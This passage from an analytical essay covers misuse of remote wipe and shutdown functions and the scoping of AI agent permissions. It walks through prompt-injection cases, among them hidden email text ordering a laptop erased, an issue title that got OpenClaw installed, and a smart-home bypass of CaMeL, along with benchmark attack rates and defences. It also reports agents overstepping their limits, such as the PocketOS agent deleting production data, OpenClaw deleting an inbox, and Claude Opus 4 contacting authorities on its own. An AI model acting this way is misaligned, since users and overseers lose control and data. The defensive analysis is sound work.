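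James McMurry, who runs a security company, thinks the rule requiring a second account to approve a wipe would have delayed the Stryker attack by perhaps five minutes. He argues in *CISA Got It Partially Right. Here's What They Missed* (2026) that a Global Administrator can create a second account, make it an approver and use it to approve the wipe. This is a serious objection, since the intruders at Stryker reportedly did create an account. Requiring approval for role changes solves part of the problem, but only if it covers every way to become an approver, including those outside Intune. The rule still works against a stolen login with fewer powers.

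McMurry would therefore leave no account with permanent Global Administrator rights. Anyone who needed them would have to activate them for a limited time with a physical security key. McMurry also wants a circuit breaker that automatically signs out any account that wipes five devices within fifteen minutes. At the average rate of wipes at Stryker, the fifth would have come in under a second. But signing the intruder out doesn't stop wipes that Intune has already accepted, so the breaker would also have to cancel any still waiting.

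A cap on daily wipes could provide much of the same protection. If a company with 80,000 devices loses 3% of them a year, it loses 2,400, or between six and seven a day, so a limit of 100 wipes a day would almost never block a legitimate one. An attacker who worked for three hours would erase 100 devices instead of 80,000. Microsoft would have to control the limit and phone the customer before raising it, so that an intruder with administrator powers couldn't raise it. Companies would give up very little, because few ever have a good reason to erase every device in one morning.

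Two-person approval takes more work in everyday use. After the attack, a customer complained to Microsoft (2026) that approvers received no alert when a request was waiting, so whoever wanted a wipe had to contact them. The customer also pointed out that no approval rule covered Autopilot reset, another command that clears Windows laptops and can do as much damage when used in bulk. A Microsoft employee replied that the company was looking into notifications.

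### Two ways to misuse a phone finder

Phone owners can remotely lock or wipe a stolen phone, and there is some evidence that this helps. After Apple introduced a lock in 2013 that makes a stolen iPhone useless to anyone else, officials reported that iPhone thefts fell by 40% in San Francisco and 25% in New York within a year. Other things may have changed too, but a thief has less reason to take a phone that nobody can use. This benefit comes from the lock, whereas Ted Lieu cites the wipe, a more drastic measure, as a model for AI shutdown.

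Samsung's version, Find My Mobile, had a lock feature meant to keep thieves out. According to NIST's *CVE-2014-8346* (2014), Samsung phones did not check where a lock code had come from, so an attacker could lock the owner out with a code of the attacker's choosing.

Samsung (2014) replied that it had fixed the problem on 13 October, eleven days before NIST published its entry, and that an attack had been possible only under four conditions. The owner had to have remote control switched on and be logged in to the Find My Mobile website, and the attacker needed a way to send a malicious link. Digital Trends' *Samsung assures people that 'Find My Mobile' is perfectly safe* lists the fourth condition, that the owner clicked on the link. The attacker didn't need the password because the owner's browser was already logged in. The link made the browser a confused deputy that sent a command the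 owner hadn't given.

Reports disagree about how much damage was possible. TechSpot wrote that an attacker could also wipe the phone, but NIST mentions only locking. Samsung says an attacker could lock, unlock or ring the phone but not access any data, and that nobody's information was compromised.

The attackers in South Korea in September 2025 did have the password. Genians Security Center's *State-Sponsored Remote Wipe Tactics Targeting Android Devices* (2025) attributes the campaign to KONNI, a hacking group it links to North Korea. One victim was a counsellor for young people who had fled the North. Another was a North Korean human rights activist, according to Asia Business Daily's *Genians Security Center*.

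The group sent emails that appeared to come from the tax service and carried malicious software. Once the software infected a computer, the intruders could watch its owner for months, sometimes through the webcam, and steal passwords. They logged in to a victim's Google account, then to the separate account that received Google's security warnings, where they deleted the warnings and emptied the trash. They then opened Find Hub, Google's service for lost Android devices, and checked where the phone was. When they saw that the victim was out, they sent commands to erase the phone and tablet.

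Google asked for the password again before the wipe, which didn't help because the intruders had it. They repeated the wipe command more than three times to keep the devices out of use. Meanwhile, they used the victim's computer, which was still logged in to the messaging app KakaoTalk, to send friends and clients a "stress relief program" that contained more malware.

The attackers erased the phone mainly to silence its notifications, which made the victim less likely to notice the messages or receive a warning from a friend. The hackers who wiped the journalist Mat Honan's phone, tablet and laptop in 2012 had a similar purpose. They had talked Apple's support staff into giving them access to his account, and wanted to keep him from taking back a Twitter account they had stolen.

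Samsung could stop the attack on its service for everyone with one update. Google had no comparable fix for the KONNI campaign, which it has said used stolen credentials and no flaw in Android or Find Hub, according to 4n6 Beat's *APT37/KONNI abuse Google Find Hub to factory‑reset Androids mid‑intrusion*. To prevent a repeat, Google would have to change the rules for a function that was working correctly, and any new rule would also apply to owners who have really lost a phone.

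Genians Security Center suggests two such rules. The first is to confirm the owner's identity with a face scan, fingerprint or PIN before a wipe. If the phone has been stolen, the owner would have to do this on another device, and an intruder who controls the owner's computer may see a PIN typed there. The second is to lock the phone first and erase it after a short delay, as the office could do with its laptops, and to show an alert on the phone. This would probably have worked against KONNI, because the victims seem to have had their phones with them and could have cancelled the order while they were out.

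### Cars that wouldn't start

In 2010 Texas Auto Center, a car dealership in Austin, fitted the cars it sold on credit with a small box under the dashboard. If a buyer fell behind on payments, staff could log in to a website and stop the car from starting or sound its horn. That February and March, more than 100 customers found their cars disabled or honking, although many had paid on time. Some missed work, and some disconnected the battery so they could sleep.

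Wired reported that police used an internet address recorded in the website's access logs to trace the commands to a 20-year-old whom the dealership had recently laid off. The dealership had closed his account, so he allegedly used a colleague's. He first looked up particular customers, then found a list of all 1,100 and started working through it alphabetically. The trouble stopped when the dealership changed every employee's password.

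The box could not stop a car that was already running. This interlock did not hinder the dealership, since a lender repossessing a car can wait until the driver parks. It also meant that an angry former employee with access to 1,100 cars caused missed shifts and towing bills but no crashes.

Many owners have since bought similar devices. A tracker that costs about $20 can report a car's position and cut its fuel or ignition if a thief drives off. In 2022 the security company BitSight examined one such model, the MV720 from the Chinese manufacturer MiCODUS, and found six serious vulnerabilities. One was a built-in master password that let an outsider send commands to any tracker as if they came from its owner. BitSight estimated that 1.5 million MiCODUS trackers were in use in 169 countries, some of them in government and military vehicles. MiCODUS hadn't fixed the flaws when BitSight and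 CISA published their warnings, so BitSight advised owners to stop using the device.

Weak passwords can do as much harm as software flaws. In 2019 a hacker told the news site Motherboard that most customers of two other tracking services had kept the default password, 123456. By trying it on long lists of usernames, he got into more than 27,000 accounts. He could then have stopped the engines of some cars if they were stationary or moving at 12 miles an hour or less, but said he had never done so. He logged in with valid credentials, which worked because the services gave every account the same password and did not make customers change it.

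Adding a tracker to protect a car from theft therefore creates a new way to attack it, because a stranger can reach the fuel cut-off through the tracker's website. The cut-off raises a as well as H, whereas Intune's wipe command mainly gave the intruders more to do with access they already had. Owners who only want to find a stolen car can buy a tracker without the cut-off and leave stopping the car to the police.

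### When the manufacturer has the key

The Texas dealership and the tracker owners wanted to keep outsiders away from a function they controlled. In other cases, the buyer worries about the manufacturer.

In 2025 Ruter, which runs public transport in Oslo, tested how two electric buses communicated, using a disused mine where no outside signal could interfere. One bus was Dutch and could not receive software updates over the air. The other was made by Yutong, a Chinese company that could access the bus's battery and power-supply controls over the mobile network to diagnose faults and install updates. Ruter concluded that Yutong could in theory stop the bus or make it unusable. It found no sign that the company had ever tried, and no way to steer the bus remotely. Yutong says it uses the connection only for maintenance and improvements.

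Yutong, the bus's manufacturer in China, has no dedicated function for stopping the bus remotely, but it can change the bus's software, which would be enough to disable it. Asking Yutong to remove a harmful function would therefore achieve nothing, and removing the connection would also end remote repairs. Ruter could disconnect a bus by taking out its SIM card, since all the traffic went through one modem. It planned to require stronger security in future purchases and to inspect updates before they reach a vehicle.

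Solar inverters raise the same problem on a larger scale. An inverter turns the direct current from solar panels into the alternating current a power grid uses. Many inverters connect to the internet so that owners can monitor them and manufacturers can update them. A grid operator may also need to turn some down on a bright day when there is too much power. In May 2025 Reuters reported that American experts had found undocumented communication devices, including mobile radios, in some Chinese inverters. Such a radio could bypass the firewall a utility uses to block contact with the manufacturer. Reuters's unnamed sources did not say how many inverters were affected or which companies had made them.

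The same Reuters report mentions that this power was used in November 2024, when an unknown number of inverters in the United States and elsewhere were disabled from China. The episode led to a commercial dispute between two suppliers, Sol-Ark and Deye. It had no reported effect on the grid, but it shows that such a shutdown is possible in peacetime and without hacking.

One disabled inverter means a higher electricity bill for one household. Losing many at once is different, because the supply of power has to match demand from second to second. Continental Europe keeps enough reserve to survive a sudden loss of about 3 gigawatts, roughly the output of three large nuclear reactors. If a typical home inverter delivers 5 kilowatts, then

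3,000,000 kW ÷ 5 kW = 600,000 inverters

would use up that reserve on a sunny day. The consultancy DNV found in 2025 that more than a dozen manufacturers each controlled considerably more than 3 gigawatts in Europe. Lithuania has chosen to leave the capability out. Under a law it passed in 2024, Chinese manufacturers may not have remote access to larger solar, wind and battery installations.

Two-person approval inside a utility would not help here, since the order wouldn't come from the utility. Feaver's always/never dilemma also looks different when the buyer and the manufacturer disagree about which uses are legitimate. A manufacturer may regard disabling an inverter as proper enforcement of a contract.

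### Disabling a plant's safety system

A refinery has one set of computers to run production and another to shut it down. The second set, called a safety instrumented system, has its own sensors to measure conditions such as pressure and temperature. If a reading passes a fixed limit, the system closes valves or shuts off burners without waiting for an operator. Engineers often design these valves so that an electric current holds them open. When the controller trips or loses power, the current stops and a spring closes the valve.

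In 2017 intruders used malicious software, which researchers named Triton, to attack Schneider Electric Triconex safety controllers at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. They moved from the company's office network to a computer that engineers used to program the controllers. Each controller has a key switch that should block changes to its program during normal operation, but someone had left the switch in the programming position. The intruders then used a previously unknown flaw in the controller to install code that would let them change its behaviour later.

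The intruders were discovered because they made a mistake. A Triconex controller has three processors that do the same calculations and compare the results. In August the intruders' changes made the processors disagree, so the controllers shut down part of the plant, as they should after an internal fault. An earlier shutdown in June had not exposed the intruders. US prosecutors later charged an employee of a Russian defence ministry research institute over the attack. Schneider Electric fixed the flaw and told customers to lock the controllers' cabinets and turn the key to programming mode only while making a change.

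An attacker can misuse a safety controller by triggering it or by disabling it. Triggering it stops production, which everyone notices at once. The shutdown may cost millions of dollars, but it puts the plant in the state its engineers consider safest. If the attacker disables the controller instead, operators see no change, and the plant runs normally, perhaps for years, until pressure rises and the controller fails to close the valve.

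The difference in risk is easy to calculate:

accidents per year = dangerous conditions per year × chance that the controller fails to act

Suppose a dangerous condition arises once every ten years. If a very reliable safety system fails to act one time in 1,000, an accident would be expected once every 10,000 years. If an attacker has disabled the system, it always fails to act, so an accident would be expected every ten years. An attacker who also controls the production computers can cause the dangerous condition the same day, for example by raising the pressure. Nobody has established that the Triton intruders planned to do this, but it is hard to see why they would put so much work into the safety controllers merely to stop production.

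Emergency shutdown systems complicate the argument for leaving drastic functions out. A plant without one has no shutdown function for an attacker to misuse, but it is always in the condition the Triton intruders were trying to create. For the refinery, q × V is so large that the only choice is how to guard the shutdown function. The erase tool is less essential because an office without it still has other protections for its files.

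### Stolen authority and software flaws

The table compares the cases by how someone was able to use the function, how far its effects reached, and whether its owner could undo them.

| Case | Credential or flaw | Targets | Reversible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stryker, 2026 | Administrator's account | Nearly 80,000 devices, by the best available report | Devices yes, files only from backups |
| Samsung Find My Mobile, 2014 | Flaw | One phone for each owner who clicked; no known victims | Yes, if limited to locking |
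| KONNI and Find Hub, 2025 | Stolen password | A few people's phones and tablets | Devices yes, files only from backups |
| Texas Auto Center, 2010 | Colleague's login | More than 100 cars | Yes |
| MiCODUS trackers, 2022 | Flaws, including a built-in password | Up to 1.5 million vehicles; no known attack | Yes, unless the car crashes |
| Yutong buses, 2025 | Manufacturer's own access | A whole fleet, in theory | Probably, by a repair or another update |
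| Solar inverters, 2024 | Apparently a supplier's own access | Unknown number | Usually, but a blackout can do lasting harm |
| Triton, 2017 | Flaw, after a long intrusion, with the key left in | One plant | A shutdown yes, an explosion no |

In most of the cases with real victims, whoever gave the order had valid authority or a valid login. Researchers found the flaws in Samsung's phones and the MiCODUS trackers before any known harmful use. Eight cases are too few for a reliable rate, and a company may never learn that somebody exploited a flaw. Still, the cases suggest that a builder who tests a drastic function thoroughly for bugs, but lets any one administrator use it on everything, leaves the more common problem unsolved.

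How easily an attack can be undone depends largely on the command the builder chose. The Texas and Stryker attackers both used someone else's login to reach a whole fleet from one website. The Texas dealership's cars started again after staff changed the passwords, but Stryker needed more than three weeks to get its factories and orders back to normal. If Intune had locked the devices and waited a day before erasing them, most of Stryker's employees might have been back at work that afternoon.

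## Whether narrower permissions protect AI agents

At Stryker and at the Texas dealership, one login could reach the whole fleet. The obvious remedy is to give each login fewer permissions. Researchers can easily test this remedy on AI agents by attacking a simulated office hundreds of times and counting how often the agent does what the attacker wants.

### From a hidden line of text to an erased disk

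An agent's authority can come from its tool list, the set of functions its developer lets it call, or from tokens, strings of characters that an outside service accepts as proof of permission. Some agents work inside the user's own account and can do whatever the user can. Noyan writes in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* that companies typically fix an agent's credentials when they set it up, and include every tool its role might ever need.

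Suppose the office agent is sorting mail, and one email contains an instruction, in white text on a white background, to erase the laptop with a certain serial number. The agent fetches the email, so the model receives the hidden instruction together with the office's own instructions. If the model follows the hidden instruction, it writes a tool call, a short structured message that names the erase tool and gives the serial number. Ordinary software around the model finds the tool on the agent's list, attaches the office's token and sends the order to the device-management service. The token is valid, so the service erases the disk.

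None of this software checks whether sorting mail requires deleting anything. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) found the same gap in LangChain, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, three kits for building agents. By default, the kits limit which tools an agent has but don't check each call and its arguments before running it.

An office could narrow the agent's permissions at several points. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists which tools the agent can see, whether the current step needs the tool the agent picked, what arguments it may use, how much data the tool returns, and how much authority the agent may pass on to other agents. In this case, the office could have hidden the erase tool while the agent sorted mail, or rejected that serial number as an argument.

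### How often injected instructions work

Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools*, gave agents 122 real tools for managing resources such as cloud servers, databases, email and files, in an isolated environment that could be reset after an attack. A language model wrote 100 ordinary requests, which needed between five and six tools on average, and 50 malicious instructions, each with a plausible reason attached. The researchers combined each ordinary request with five random malicious instructions, producing 500 attacks for each of four models in each of two settings.

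On average, the attacks succeeded 90.55% of the time when the agents chose each step after seeing the result of the last one, and 79.05% of the time when they wrote a plan first. The models were only slightly less likely to comply when the harm was irreversible. GPT-5 complied with 87.64% of the attempts to destroy data when it worked step by step, and with 74.42% when it had a plan.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that more capable models are easier to misuse because they follow complex instructions better. In the step-by-step setting, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash both exceeded 90%, compared with 85.8% for DeepSeek-V3. But the study covered only four models, and the order reversed when the agents planned first, with GPT-5 at 71.2% and DeepSeek-V3 at 87.8%.

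Other tests give much lower rates. Many of them use *AgentDojo* (2024), a benchmark with a simulated bank, travel agency, office and Slack workspace. It pairs each user task with an attack and measures how often the agent carries out the attacker's goal and how often it still completes the user's task. Recent models mostly resist its standard attacks. *aiAuthZ* (2026) tried one on two 2026 models with no added defence, and it failed in all 20 cases on each. *AutoDojo* (2026), which generates new attacks, reports that a fixed attack worked on DeepSeek-v4-Pro less than 10% of the time. A defence called PIGuard stopped that attack completely, but AutoDojo's own attacks still succeeded against the defended model in 8.2% of cases.

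A rate per attempt is not the same as a, the yearly chance that an attacker gets to use the function. If each attempt works with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts works is

1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>

If each email has an 8% chance of success, an attacker who sends 30 has a 92% chance of getting at least one through. If each has a 1% chance, the attacker's chance is still 26%. These figures assume that attempts on the same model are independent. They probably aren't, since a model that resists one wording may resist most similar ones, so the true figures are likely lower. But emails cost almost nothing to send, so an office can't rely on a model that refuses only most of the time.

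### Agents that pick stronger tools than they need

An agent can also misuse a permission when nobody is attacking it. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) built 544 simulated scenarios, each with a task and six tools. All six tools could complete the task, but three had more power than it required. The weaker tools sometimes returned temporary errors, such as a failed connection. The researchers checked whether, within five turns, the agent used a stronger tool before trying all the weaker ones.

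Six of the eleven models chose a stronger tool over a weaker one in more than 30% of scenarios. The small model Qwen3-8B had the highest rate, 64.9%, while Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. Models did this more often after errors. GPT-5.2 started with a stronger tool in 5 scenarios, but turned to one in 13 scenarios after trying one weaker tool, and in 35 after trying two.

Ordinary safety training didn't reliably help. Yang and colleagues tested a method that teaches agents to refuse harmful requests. It cut one small model's score for harmful behaviour from 41.9% to 6.7%, but the same model then chose needlessly strong tools in 60.7% of scenarios, up from 50.4%. Telling the agent to prefer weaker tools helped, but less so once those tools had started to fail. Training aimed specifically at tool choice cut the rate at which Qwen3-8B chose needlessly strong tools from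 64.9% to 27%.

The tools were simulated and the situations deliberately awkward, so the rates don't carry over directly to real offices. But they suggest that an unneeded permission adds to m, the harm from mistakes, as well as to the harm an attacker can do.

### Hiding the tool until the task needs it

The simplest way to narrow permissions is to give the agent a different tool list for each task. Iyer and Babu, whose risk weights for tools are 0, 1 and 4, go further and recalculate the list at every step. Each tool comes with a description of the facts it requires and the facts it produces. A risky tool also requires an authorisation, such as "recipient confirmed". The procedure is:

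1. If the agent has reached its goal, show it no tools.
2. Otherwise, find the cheapest sequence of tools that leads from the known facts to the goal.
3. Take the tools that could run next in that sequence, and remove any risky one whose authorisation is missing.
4. If no tool is left, show the least risky one that can obtain a missing authorisation, for example by asking the user to confirm.
5. If no trusted tool can obtain it, stop and ask for help.

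The cost of a sequence is

cost = number of steps + λ × total risk

where λ sets how strongly the software avoids risk. Iyer and Babu normally use 2. A shortcut with a single delete command then costs 1 + 2 × 4 = 9, so the software prefers any harmless route of up to eight steps.

A test of the method used a simple program that follows every injected instruction whose tool is visible to it, so the results didn't depend on whether a model would refuse. With all of the roughly 100 tools visible, all 240 attacks worked. When only the next useful tool was visible, regardless of risk, 25% worked. With the full procedure, none worked, and the program still completed every task. Attack success rates for seven commercial models were also 25% with only the next useful tool visible and zero with the full procedure, which increased the amount of text they used by about 17% on average.

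All seven models scored exactly 25% because Iyer and Babu wrote the 80 test tasks and gave 20 of them a dangerous shortcut. The figure reflects how they built the test, so it can't be used to predict how often real attacks would work. The choice of λ also matters. At 0.5, the software blocked half of the tasks that legitimately needed a risky tool.

The method fails if an attacker can forge an authorisation. When Iyer and Babu let injected text do this, 25% of attacks worked again. Their benchmark is rather lax about authorisation, since it lists reading an email as the step that supplies approval to delete it. However, they say such approvals come from verified data or the user, not from the email's wording.

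In the office example, hiding the erase tool from the agent while it sorts mail would stop the attack that uses the line of white text. It wouldn't stop a fake theft report, because the agent needs the tool to handle a real one.

### Checking every call against a policy

A list of allowed tools doesn't restrict the arguments an agent passes to them, so an agent that can send Slack messages to the user can also send them to a stranger. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) puts a separate program between the agent and its tools. The program checks each call against a written set of rules, such as one allowing Slack messages only to Alice, and blocks any call that no rule allows. A language model writes the rules from the user's request.

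The policy sometimes has to expand. In the paper's example, Alice tells the agent to do whatever a to-do email says, so the policy initially allows only a search for that email. The to-do is to summarize her recent mail and post the summary to her Slack, so the agent now needs permission to read the mail and post the message. But one of the recent emails contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to an outsider, and a language model fooled by it might propose permission for that as well.

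Progent uses a solver, a program that can prove whether one set of rules allows anything that another doesn't. Let A(P) be all the calls that policy P allows. A change from P to a new policy P′ takes effect automatically only if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

which means that the new policy allows nothing the old one forbade. Any other change needs approval.

With GPT-4o as the model and no defence, attacks succeeded 39.9% of the time on AgentDojo and 70.3% of the time on a second benchmark, ASB. Progent cut these rates to 1.0% and 3.9%, and the agent still completed about as many tasks as before. Shi and colleagues obtained these figures with a setting that approves every expansion of permissions, to imitate a careless user. The result is more impressive because it didn't rely on careful approval, but the solver's guarantee contributed nothing to it. The 1.0% depends on the language model rarely proposing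 a bad rule, and an attacker who knows the design would try to make it propose one.

When a person reviewed the policies, attack success on AgentDojo fell to zero. *Bounded Agents* (2026) also measured zero attack success for Progent in a separate test with hand-written policies. In that test, the agent completed 59.7% of the banking tasks and 88.5% of the office tasks while under attack.

On ASB, most of the attacks that got through used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones. Shi and colleagues doubt that a person could have told the two apart without knowing in advance which tools to trust.

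Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, object to using language models to limit an agent's permissions because the models can't give firm guarantees, and to hand-written policies because they take expertise to write. Their software uses scopes, the named permissions that online services already offer, such as read-only access to a calendar. Some scopes contain others, and MiniScope calculates the least permissive set that covers the tools a task needs. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) points out that Zhu and colleagues don't discuss whether there is only one such set. One set might let an agent read every file and another let it edit a single folder. Neither contains the other, so somebody has to judge which would let an attacker do less harm. A scope may also be too broad for the task. Permission to delete calendar events, for example, might cover every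 event, not only the one the user wants to cancel.

A strict policy can block unusual actions when the user most needs help. *aiAuthZ* tested a list of approved payees on AgentDojo's banking tasks. With no attack present, the share of tasks completed fell from 100% to 80%, because the list blocked a legitimate first payment to a new payee. Both models resisted the attack without the list, so it brought no benefit on this test.

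### Following the information

Checking calls one at a time misses harm that comes from a combination of them. Chu notes that an attack may consist entirely of authorised actions. Krebs on Security (2026) describes the programmer Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send messages out. Each may be harmless alone, but together they let an attacker trick the agent into sending the private data out.

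*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes SEAgent, a system that tracks what has reached an agent during a task. It uses mandatory access control, in which fixed rules apply whatever the agent decides. SEAgent labels each tool by what it can do and how much its output should be trusted. Under one rule, an agent that has read unfiltered material from outside is not allowed to then use a tool to make a change of moderate or high sensitivity.

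SEAgent reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.14% to zero. But Ji and colleagues measured task completion only on other benchmarks, so it isn't clear how many legitimate AgentDojo tasks the rules would also have blocked. On one of the other benchmarks, the share of correct tool calls fell from 79.27% to 71.34% for tasks with two tools and rose slightly for the rest. SEAgent raised two false alarms, both when an agent looked something up on Wikipedia and then tried to record health data or book an appointment. Ji and colleagues suggest labelling Wikipedia as trusted, which would stop these alarms, but the label is questionable because anyone can edit the site.

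That rule would protect the office's laptops completely, because every theft report is unfiltered material from outside. But it would also prevent the agent from ever erasing a stolen laptop, so q, the yearly chance that the function meets a real need, would fall to zero.

CaMeL, a design by Debenedetti and colleagues, divides the work between two language models. One plans the tool calls from the user's request alone, and the other processes the untrusted text but does no planning, so an injected instruction can't add a step. This separation is stronger than in the planning agents that Zhang and colleagues tested, where 79% of the attacks still succeeded even though the agents followed a plan.

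Ji and colleagues got around CaMeL in a simulated smart home. The owner told the agent to give a daughter access to the front door and said that her ID was in a recent message. CaMeL correctly planned to read the message and grant access. But the attacker had added text with a different ID to the message, so the agent gave the attacker access. The attack didn't change the plan, only the ID used as an argument. Fixing the plan in advance also rules out tasks like Alice's to-do list, where the agent can't know the steps until it has read the email.

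All these checks have to run somewhere the agent can't tamper with them, which is difficult to arrange when a coding agent can edit files and run commands. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) sets the agent's maximum permissions before it reads any text in the software project, and any helper agents get their authority from within that limit. *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (2026) moves the check into seL4, the core of an operating system. The agent runs in a compartment with channels only to the functions its task needs. In one test, a script simulates an attacker who has full control of the agent.

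### When a person has to approve

Several of these designs pass the hard cases to a person. In Progent's AgentDojo tests, only 6% of policy changes needed approval. At that rate, if the office agent handled 200 emails a day and each led to two policy changes, someone would get 24 requests a day, or 6,000 in a working year. If only one of those were an attack, few people would still be reading carefully enough to catch it after approving so many legitimate requests.

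Shi and colleagues tested the two extremes, a reviewer who checks everything and one who approves everything. Attack success rates differed by only one percentage point, so reviewer fatigue would have mattered little in that test. Fatigue would matter more against attacks written to fool the model that proposes the rules, because a tired reviewer would then be the last protection.

SEAgent can also prompt the user about a blocked action, and the user can choose to always allow that pattern. This reduces the number of prompts, but carelessly clicking that option creates a standing permission. The office would do better to require approval less often. Approval suits the erase tool better than routine work, because employees lose only a few laptops a year and a request to erase one would stand out.

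The confirmation must also come from a person. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, PocketOS founder Crane wants services to require a confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself, such as a text message to the owner. Crane had just seen an agent destroy the company's production data, which had little protection against it.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

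The deletion at PocketOS, which the AI Incident Database dates to 24 April 2026, was a mistake, not an attack. Nobody had planted an instruction or stolen a password.

PocketOS makes software for car rental companies to manage bookings and vehicles. Its coding agent, running in the programming tool Cursor, was working in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing. When a login didn't match, the agent tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume. It used a token it found in an unrelated file, and the deletion took nine seconds.

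The token, which PocketOS had meant only for web domains, covered everything in its account with the hosting company Railway. Abdelwahab explains that customers could also create tokens for a single workspace or project. A narrower token might not have protected the data, though. According to The Daily WTF, even the narrowest one could do anything within one environment, so a token for changing the live system's domains could also delete that system's data. None of these tokens could be limited to changing domains, which was what PocketOS needed.

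The other protections failed for different reasons. PocketOS had given the agent written safety rules, and Cursor had instructed it never to run destructive commands unless the user asked, but nothing enforced these instructions. Railway's system accepted any valid token without requiring confirmation. Separating testing from live data didn't help, because the token worked on both. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. That may be true, but a model's later account of its own reasons is weak evidence.

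The next morning, a Saturday, people arrived to collect cars from rental companies that had no record of their bookings. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping the rental companies reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered the data, and Tom's Hardware reports that Railway and Crane's company are working together to improve Railway's tools.

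The agent behaved much like the models that Yang and colleagues tested, which turned to stronger tools when something went wrong. It would have been hard to give the agent fewer tools, because a coding agent needs to run commands and send web requests. Keeping the token off the computer would have worked. As Noyan puts it, a credential that isn't in the agent's context can't be misused, however the agent reasons. Railway now offers agents a connection that leaves no token on disk. The user signs in through a browser and chooses which projects the agent may reach, and the permission soon expires. Crane, writing before the data came back, complained that this still didn't limit what the agent could do within those projects.

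A week after the incident, Railway (2026) announced a 48-hour delay on deletions, which helps even if someone again creates a token with too many permissions.

### Agents with everything

OpenClaw, an open-source agent released in November 2025, takes the opposite approach to least privilege. It runs on the user's computer and acts without waiting for instructions. According to Krebs on Security, it is most useful when it has complete access to the user's digital life, including email, calendar, files and chat apps.

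Some users had also left its control page open to the internet. In early 2026 Jamieson O'Reilly, who tests companies' security, found hundreds of such pages in a quick search. From a misconfigured page, a stranger could read every password and token the agent used, go through months of private messages and write to the owner's contacts in the owner's name. The stranger could also change what the owner saw, for example by hiding messages. Such a page raises a because it gives attackers a new way in that doesn't require prompt injection. The agent's wide permissions raise H, the added harm of an attack.

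Another case involved a mistake by the agent OpenClaw. In February, Summer Yue, who directs safety and alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, told it to confirm before acting, but it began deleting the messages in Yue's inbox anyway. Yue couldn't stop it from a phone and had to run to the computer. A model may not follow an instruction to ask first. If the agent had had permission to read and label mail but not to delete it, Yue wouldn't have lost any messages even if the agent ignored the instruction.

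An attacker also installed OpenClaw on other people's computers. Cline, an AI coding assistant, used a Claude agent to sort problem reports, which anyone could file on its project page. On 28 January an attacker filed a report whose title contained an instruction to install a certain package. By exploiting several more flaws, the attacker got the package into an official Cline update, and thousands of computers received a copy of OpenClaw with full access to the system. An agent that sorts reports needs to read and label them but has no reason to install software. A short tool list would therefore not have hindered its work and could have stopped the attack at its first step.

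### What this does for the office

Without scoping, the office's expected loss from attacks (a × H) was 1% × $800,000, or $8,000 a year. Suppose half of the successful attacks use hidden text in ordinary mail and half use a fake theft report. If the office hides the erase tool except when the agent is handling a theft report, the hidden text stops working, a falls to 0.5%, and the expected loss falls to $4,000. The loss may rise again, because an attacker whose hidden text fails can write a fake theft report instead, which takes no technical skill. Progent's fortyfold reduction on AgentDojo is also too optimistic a guide for the office, because most AgentDojo attacks tried to make the agent do something the user's task didn't require.

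Limiting the arguments helps more, because it lowers H. The device-management service could be set to erase only the laptop registered to the employee whose account sent the request. An attacker who takes over one employee's account could then erase one laptop, at a cost of $2,000. Even if that happened once every five years, the expected loss would be 20% × $2,000, or $400 a year. The rule would also lower m, because it would block most requests with mistyped serial numbers.

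The rule would also block some genuine reports, because an employee whose laptop is stolen may have to report the theft from a colleague's account. If that happens in one theft out of ten, the tool's yearly benefit, q × V, falls from $20,000 to $18,000. The office loses that $2,000 a year but saves $7,600 in expected losses from attacks. This is about the same trade-off as requiring two independent approvers, but it doesn't require anyone to be available at eleven at night.

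Many tasks don't allow such a tight rule. *AutoDojo* sorted AgentDojo's banking tasks by how much the user had left for the agent to decide. With Gemini 2.5 Flash and no defence, attacks succeeded in 13.9% of cases when the user had specified everything, and in 66.7% when the user had left the action itself open. The open tasks are also the hardest to write a policy for, since nobody can list the necessary permissions in advance. A coding agent repairing an unfamiliar system needs a command line, and its owner can more easily limit which machines and access tokens it can reach than which commands it runs.

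Narrower permissions also do little when the agent has to rely on outside text to decide whether to act. The clearest example is a report that a laptop has been stolen. The office can specify in advance who may make a request and for which laptop, but these limits don't establish whether the laptop was really stolen. An invoice from a new supplier raises the same problem.

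## Whether an AI system can recognise the rare legitimate case

If the office agent decides for itself whether a laptop was really stolen, attackers can exploit its readiness to act just by staging a situation in which it would act.

An IT worker who receives an odd theft report can phone the employee, but a model often has only the text in front of it, which the attacker may have written.

### Models that report their users

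In May 2025 Anthropic described this kind of readiness in the system card for Claude Opus 4, a safety report published with the model. When the model encountered flagrant wrongdoing by its users and had command-line access and instructions such as "take initiative" or "act boldly", it frequently took drastic steps, including locking users out of systems and sending bulk emails to journalists and the police.

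In one test, the model managed information for a simulated drug company. Its instructions were to follow its conscience even where that conflicted with routine procedures. While answering a simple question from a simulated user, the model found files about a plan to hide from regulators 55 serious adverse events in a drug trial. Before the user could respond, the model emailed a summary to the FDA and a government inspector, with copies to the financial regulator's whistleblower address and a news organisation.

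Anthropic considered such reports "perhaps appropriate in principle" but warned that they could misfire if the model had incomplete or misleading information. In 414 test conversations, Opus 4 took surprising, high-impact actions in 58, compared with 36 for the smaller Claude Sonnet 4. Not all of these actions were reports of wrongdoing, and many of the tests were designed to provoke problematic behaviour, so the counts are weak evidence about ordinary use.

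Other developers' models behave similarly. Dubach's *Your AI Assistant Might Rat You Out* describes an experiment in which Simon Willison gave models evidence of fraud and an email tool. Willison concluded that "they pretty much all will" report the fraud.

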